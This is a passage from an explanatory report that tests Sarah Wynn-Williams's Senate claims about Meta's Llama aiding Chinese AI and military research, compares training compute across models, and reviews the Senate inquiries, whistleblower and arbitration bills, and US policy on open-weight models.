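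This is probably the best evidence for a version of her claim. But the library's developers now write new models as edits of old ones, so some of the overlap reflects how they work, and Türkoğlu cautions that the counts measure reuse of code, not influence on design. The code also doesn't include the training, which is the expensive part. According to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, including trillions generated by earlier Qwen models. That is more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The report compares Qwen 3 with Llama as a competitor, and the largest Qwen 3 base model beat Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on 14 of the team's 15 tests.

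It is hard to say what Chinese developers would have done if Meta had never released Llama. In 2023 it gave them a tested recipe and probably saved them some failed experiments. But others had already published most of the techniques, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had the engineers and chips to train large models themselves. They might have been slower without Llama, but the claim "would not be possible" is very unlikely to be true.

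### One tenth of the computing power

Wynn-Williams also wrote that the two Chinese models use about one tenth of the computing power "needed to run" Llama. The *Wired* article she cites gave that figure for training DeepSeek's model, which happens once and is separate from the computing power used each time the model answers a question.

For training, the figure is about right. DeepSeek reports that V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey that has since been updated, lists 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, so V3 needed about one eleventh as many. The chips were similar. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and DeepSeek used the H800, a version with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek's total leaves out earlier research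 and trial runs. The further training for R1 added only about 5 per cent to V3's total.

A common rule of thumb explains the gap. The number of calculations in training is roughly six times the parameters in use per token, multiplied by the number of tokens:

- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

The ratio is again about eleven. The two companies trained their models on nearly the same amount of text, so almost all of the saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek did not get from Llama. Her figure is therefore evidence against her claim that DeepSeek built its model on Llama.

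One tenth is also a fair estimate for running V3, because the computation for each token depends mainly on the number of parameters in use. But V3 needs more memory than Llama, since all 671 billion parameters have to be available. R1 also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which can use up much of the saving in computation.

The *Wired* article came out three months before Qwen 3, so it cannot support the figure for that model. By the same rule of thumb, the largest Qwen 3 model took about one eighth as much computation to train as Llama 3.1 405B and takes about one eighteenth as much to run, per token.

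### ChatBIT and the "straight line"

The military claim is better supported. In her testimony, Wynn-Williams referred to "recent revelations" that China was developing military AI models that relied on Llama. Roll Call's report on the hearing, *Whistleblower*, links the remark to a Reuters story from the previous autumn.

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, so that it could help gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. They reported that it outperformed some other models, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether the military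 had put ChatBIT into service.

Wynn-Williams told Grassley that Chinese researchers had used Llama "for AI weapons". That describes ChatBIT poorly, since it answers questions. But the same Reuters story described a paper in which two researchers at a state-owned aircraft manufacturer used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming an enemy's electronics from the air. This is closer to a weapon, but it was also research, and no such system is known to be in use.

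Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its usage policy. It also said the role of a single outdated model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. According to Roll Call, Meta also pointed to the many other open models available from both countries. Such use does break the policy, but the policy offers little protection because Meta has no practical way to enforce it against a Chinese military laboratory.

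Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. But fine-tuning uses little data compared with the original training. If the researchers added so little, nearly everything ChatBIT could do came from Meta's model. Pineau's remark is a good reason to doubt that ChatBIT was a military breakthrough, but it doesn't suggest that Llama was unimportant to it.

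Chinese military researchers did use Llama. Wynn-Williams draws a "straight line" from Facebook's briefings to these models, but the researchers did not need a briefing to get Llama. Meta initially limited the first version to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights online within about a week. From July 2023, almost anyone could download Llama 2 after accepting a licence.

Wynn-Williams's link between the briefings and Chinese military AI depends on people or knowledge from the briefings having later contributed to ChatBIT or a similar project, and she offered no evidence of that. The company's decisions to brief Chinese officials and to release Llama were separate, and the military researchers would have had Llama even if Facebook had never spoken to the Chinese government.

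### Who builds on whom now

Chinese developers depend less on Llama than they did in 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek still built two of its small versions of R1 on Llama models, but it built more of them on Qwen models. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a weak source because it was compiled by machine and updated later, describes Qwen 3.5, from February 2026, as a clear departure from the design of earlier Qwen models. In Türkoğlu's count of reused code, which runs to November 2026, Llama is the most common source, with 80 borrowed blocks, and DeepSeek-V3 is now second, with 13.

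Some American developers have started to build on Chinese models. The coding company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta's staff were using Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, to help train a new model code-named Avocado. According to the report, they were distilling from these models, which means training on their outputs rather than starting from their weights. These examples suggest that help also runs from China to America, though they do not show how common the practice is.

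### Her theory of Meta's motive

Hawley asked Wynn-Williams why Facebook would want to help China with AI. Part of her answer was about competition between companies that publish their models and companies, such as OpenAI, that mostly keep theirs private. She suggested that if Meta wanted open models to win, a strong Chinese rival would be useful, because Meta could tell Washington that America had to win and that Meta was "the American open source option". When Hawley expanded on this idea, Wynn-Williams agreed that it would put Meta in a very strong position.

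The theory is right that Meta has made this argument and found it useful. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Zuckerberg told investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that it was important for it to be American. He had made a similar case for open models in an essay six months earlier.

But a company can exploit a rival's success without having wanted it, and Wynn-Williams cited no document or conversation showing that Meta wanted a rival to succeed. She also offered the theory tentatively, as something "you could say". She dates the briefings to before Llama, so the theory can't explain them, and she had already given a simpler motive for them, profit. The rivalry also did not turn out well for Meta. DeepSeek and Qwen gave developers free alternatives to Llama, and Meta ended up using one of them to train its own model.

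## How Congress and AI policy responded

Senators responded to Wynn-Williams's claims with letters and investigations, and two of them used her case to argue for bills they were already working on. Zuckerberg does not appear to have testified, no committee appears to have published findings, and neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The American government has encouraged companies to release open-weight models, though her claims about Llama might seem to call for limits on them.

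### The Senate investigations

The first inquiry began before she testified, when the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg on 1 April 2025, relying on press reports about her book and on internal Facebook records. Ron Johnson, the Wisconsin Republican who chairs the subcommittee, signed the letter with Blumenthal and Hawley. They gave Meta until 21 April to produce records since 2014 on its dealings with Chinese officials, the undersea cable, the apps it launched in China and the censorship requests it had received from any government. They also requested all of Meta's records on the use of its AI models, including Llama, by the People's Liberation Army, DeepSeek or any arm of the Communist Party.

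The senators' letter asks about AI models that Meta developed, alone or with others. The press release from Senator Ron Johnson's office, *Sens. Johnson, Blumenthal, Hawley Open Investigation into Meta for Alleged Collaboration* (2025), misstated this request by referring to models developed "by or in collaboration with the CCP". Wynn-Williams did not tell the Senate that Meta had built a model with the CCP.

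The day after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley invited Zuckerberg to testify under oath at a second hearing, to be called "A Time for Truth, Part II". His letter, which his office published in *'We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth'* (2025), set no date for the hearing. It repeated Wynn-Williams's claims that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI and that the Chinese military had used Meta's technology, but did not mention DeepSeek.

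According to the news site NOTUS, Hawley also said senators might need to refer Zuckerberg to the Justice Department over his statements to Congress about China. But the usual time limit for prosecuting a federal crime is five years, and the statements examined at the hearing dated from 2017 and 2018, so a prosecution would probably have needed a more recent false statement.

Fifteen months later, on 16 July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley wrote again, this time about Meta's treatment of Wynn-Williams. His office published the letter in *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026). He argued that the cost and stress of the arbitration would deter other whistleblowers even if Meta lost. He asked for Meta's legal bills, the basis of its financial demand, and any records of it monitoring her or her family. He also asked Meta to name everyone it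 had started proceedings against since 2016 to enforce a confidentiality or non-disparagement term, which would show whether its pursuit of her is unusual.

In his last request, Hawley asked Meta to identify any factual claim in Wynn-Williams's testimony that it disputes and explain why. Meta has never done this in its public statements, so an answer would be valuable. The deadline was 14 August 2026, and neither side appears to have published a reply.

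Hawley's summary overstated Wynn-Williams's testimony. He wrote that she had accused Meta of helping to develop Chinese models that "steal IP from Americans", and of doing so to promote its own models. She had said nothing about those models stealing IP, and had offered the motive only as a possibility.

Judging by Hawley's July letter, little had happened since the hearing. He wrote that his subcommittee "is investigating" whether Meta's executives misled Congress and whether anyone had obstructed its inquiry. He mentioned no second hearing, and the only Meta responses he quoted were public statements. Grassley, who had sent Meta separate questions, complained in March 2026 that its answers were incomplete. All these letters were requests. Senate committees can issue legally binding subpoenas, but there is no public sign that they have done so here.

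### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Wynn-Williams's case helped Senator Chuck Grassley argue for a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but it was not the reason he wrote it. He told the hearing that he was already working on the bill and had recently written to OpenAI about its efforts to silence whistleblowers. He introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate on 15 May 2025, and four of its six sponsors had questioned Wynn-Williams five weeks earlier. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cited restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies in general to justify the bill.

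A case at OpenAI is a closer example of the problem he described. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement in 2024. Unlike Wynn-Williams, who had signed her agreement, Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

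The U.S. Senate's text covers current and former employees and contractors. It protects them when they report either of two things to Congress, a regulator, law enforcement or a superior:

- an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security;
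- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone, such as a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means.

They need only reasonably believe that they are reporting one of these. The employer may not dismiss, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against them for it, even after the job has ended. A person who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department, but can go to a federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. No contract, including an arbitration agreement, can waive these rights.

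The bill would have partly protected Wynn-Williams. She could have told Congress about the AI briefings if she reasonably believed the company was ignoring a danger to national security. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from groups that support the bill, concludes that an employer could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report. The emergency arbitrator's view that she could not talk even informally to lawmakers would then have been hard to defend, at least on AI. The bill's broad definition of AI might also cover a censorship tool that recognises images, but probably not the plan to share user data.

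The bill would not have protected the book because, as Gitau and colleagues point out, it has no provision for disclosures to the public. Meta started the arbitration over the book a month before Wynn-Williams testified. The bill also would not stop a company from putting a non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban on terms that discourage protected reports, modelled on an existing SEC rule, because an employee who doesn't know that a clause is unenforceable may stay silent anyway.

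They would also let a court step in before a retaliation case is over. An early order halting the arbitration would help Wynn-Williams more than the bill's main remedies, reinstatement and double back pay, because Facebook had dismissed her more than seven years before the dispute over her book.

The bill has made little progress. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred the bill to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup listed no committee activity as of July 2026, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before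 the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### The FAIR Act and other bills

According to Lima-Strong's transcript of the hearing, Blumenthal called Wynn-Williams's experience "kind of a textbook example" of the problems with forced arbitration. He is the lead Senate sponsor of the Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal Act, or FAIR Act, which would make arbitration agreements signed before a dispute arose unenforceable in employment, consumer, antitrust and civil rights cases. The House passed versions of the bill in 2019 and 2022, well before her case, but the Senate passed neither.

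The FAIR Act would probably have helped her more than Grassley's bill. Meta would have had to ask a judge, in public, for the kind of prior restraint that American courts almost never allow. But the non-disparagement clause would have survived, and Meta could still have sued her for damages. The timing of the dispute, which also affects her lawsuit, could have counted against her, because earlier versions of the Act applied only to disputes that arose after it became law. Passing a similar version now would therefore probably not end her arbitration.

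In her November 2026 Orwell lecture, quoted in Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, Wynn-Williams described a fight with a large company as "one person against a building full of lawyers". Neither bill would pay for a whistleblower's lawyers during a case, though Grassley's would make the employer cover the legal costs of a whistleblower who won.

The Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, became law in May 2025, after Wynn-Williams testified, but the Senate had passed it before her testimony. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their own AI bill. The two senators had worked together on AI before the hearing, and the bill has no evident link to her claims.

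### Her argument about AI companies

Wynn-Williams also argued more broadly that AI companies use the fear of China to avoid regulation. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told the hearing that opponents of her bill to stop large platforms from favouring their own products kept warning her it would let China dominate. Klobuchar said she had checked with the heads of the FBI and the CIA, who did not endorse the bill but did not think it would harm national security. Wynn-Williams replied that Meta gives the same warning about AI even though, she said, no company has done more to help China gain a technological advantage. She did not support that claim by comparing Meta with other companies, such as Nvidia, which sold DeepSeek's engineers the type of chip they trained on.

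In her written answers, Wynn-Williams said that companies like Meta want policymakers to believe that their interests and the nation's are "one and the same". She also wrote that Meta had come to favour regulation that worked as a "moat", because smaller rivals could not afford to comply, and that it had spent more than $24 million on US lobbying in 2024. This is compatible with her complaint that Meta resists regulation, since a large company can fight rules that threaten its business and support rules that mainly burden its competitors.

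When Senator Booker asked whether Meta's new approach to content moderation would protect young users, Wynn-Williams said her experience made her "deeply skeptical" of any self-regulatory approach from the company. She cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta's AI chatbots had engaged in sexual conversations with underage users. She did not propose rules for developing advanced AI, such as mandatory safety tests.

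What she saw at Facebook supports part of this argument. If the company offered to help China do without Cisco and IBM, lawmakers have good reason to discount its appeals to patriotism. But a self-interested argument can still be correct, and Facebook's conduct in 2015 can't show whether a particular rule would slow American AI.

She also wrote that DeepSeek's innovations are real and undermine the claim that America's dominant companies build the best AI, but that its model would not have been possible without Llama. The second point weakens the first, because the more DeepSeek depended on Llama, the less its success counts against those companies.

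The opposing argument is that regulation puts burdens on American developers that their Chinese rivals do not face. Zuckerberg made this argument in an August 2026 essay, quoted in International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026). He wrote that American laboratories face many additional restrictions on training data, and that Washington must reduce this friction if it wants American open models to lead. Wynn-Williams warned the senators about this kind of argument, and Meta would benefit from looser restrictions.

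The argument is more persuasive when applied to limits on open models. Anyone can already download capable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. If American companies stopped publishing theirs, many developers would build on Chinese models instead, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The United States would lose influence over the software that others build on, and China would still have its own models.

### Policy on open-weight models

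Wynn-Williams told Hawley that national security was one consideration in the debate over open and closed models, and that it was unclear which would prevail. She did not ask the Senate to restrict open models.

The federal government was considering whether to restrict open-weight models before Wynn-Williams testified. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the models but not restricting them for the time being. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import and export of AI technology between the United States and China. Read literally, the export ban might have applied to an American company that published a model for anyone to download. Congress has not passed the bill.

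The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, firmly supported open models. It leaves developers to decide whether to release a model openly, but calls on the government to create a supportive environment for those who do. It argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. Zuckerberg had made a similar argument to investors that January. The plan also proposes enforcing export controls on chips more strictly and evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It does not mention Wynn-Williams or her claims.

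In September 2026, three American security agencies alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had exploited American AI by a different method, "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that the government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

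Companies that keep their weights private are vulnerable to distillation too. The accusation does not support Wynn-Williams's claim that DeepSeek was built on Llama, and it suggests that Chinese developers would have kept learning from American models even if Meta had never published one.

Some people in Washington want to block Chinese models from the American market. Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* in July 2026 that a ban was "not an effective solution" and that the United States should fix the bottlenecks where it is behind (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*). He also criticised rivals, apparently OpenAI and Anthropic, for wanting the government to restrict the most powerful models, which he thought would concentrate power in too few hands.

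A ban on Chinese open models would have removed some of Meta's strongest open-weight competitors from the US market, so his opposition does not fit the view that Meta was simply exploiting fear of China. But Meta had other reasons to oppose a ban. Its staff had reportedly used Qwen to help train a model, and a government that banned Chinese open models might then restrict American ones.

In the August essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would publish Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models, and a group of models called Muse Glimmer. He presented the release as a challenge to Chinese competitors, much as Wynn-Williams had suggested Meta would. Once the weights are public, Chinese companies and military researchers can download them as easily as they downloaded Llama 2. How much they gain depends on how much better Muse Spark is than the models they already have.
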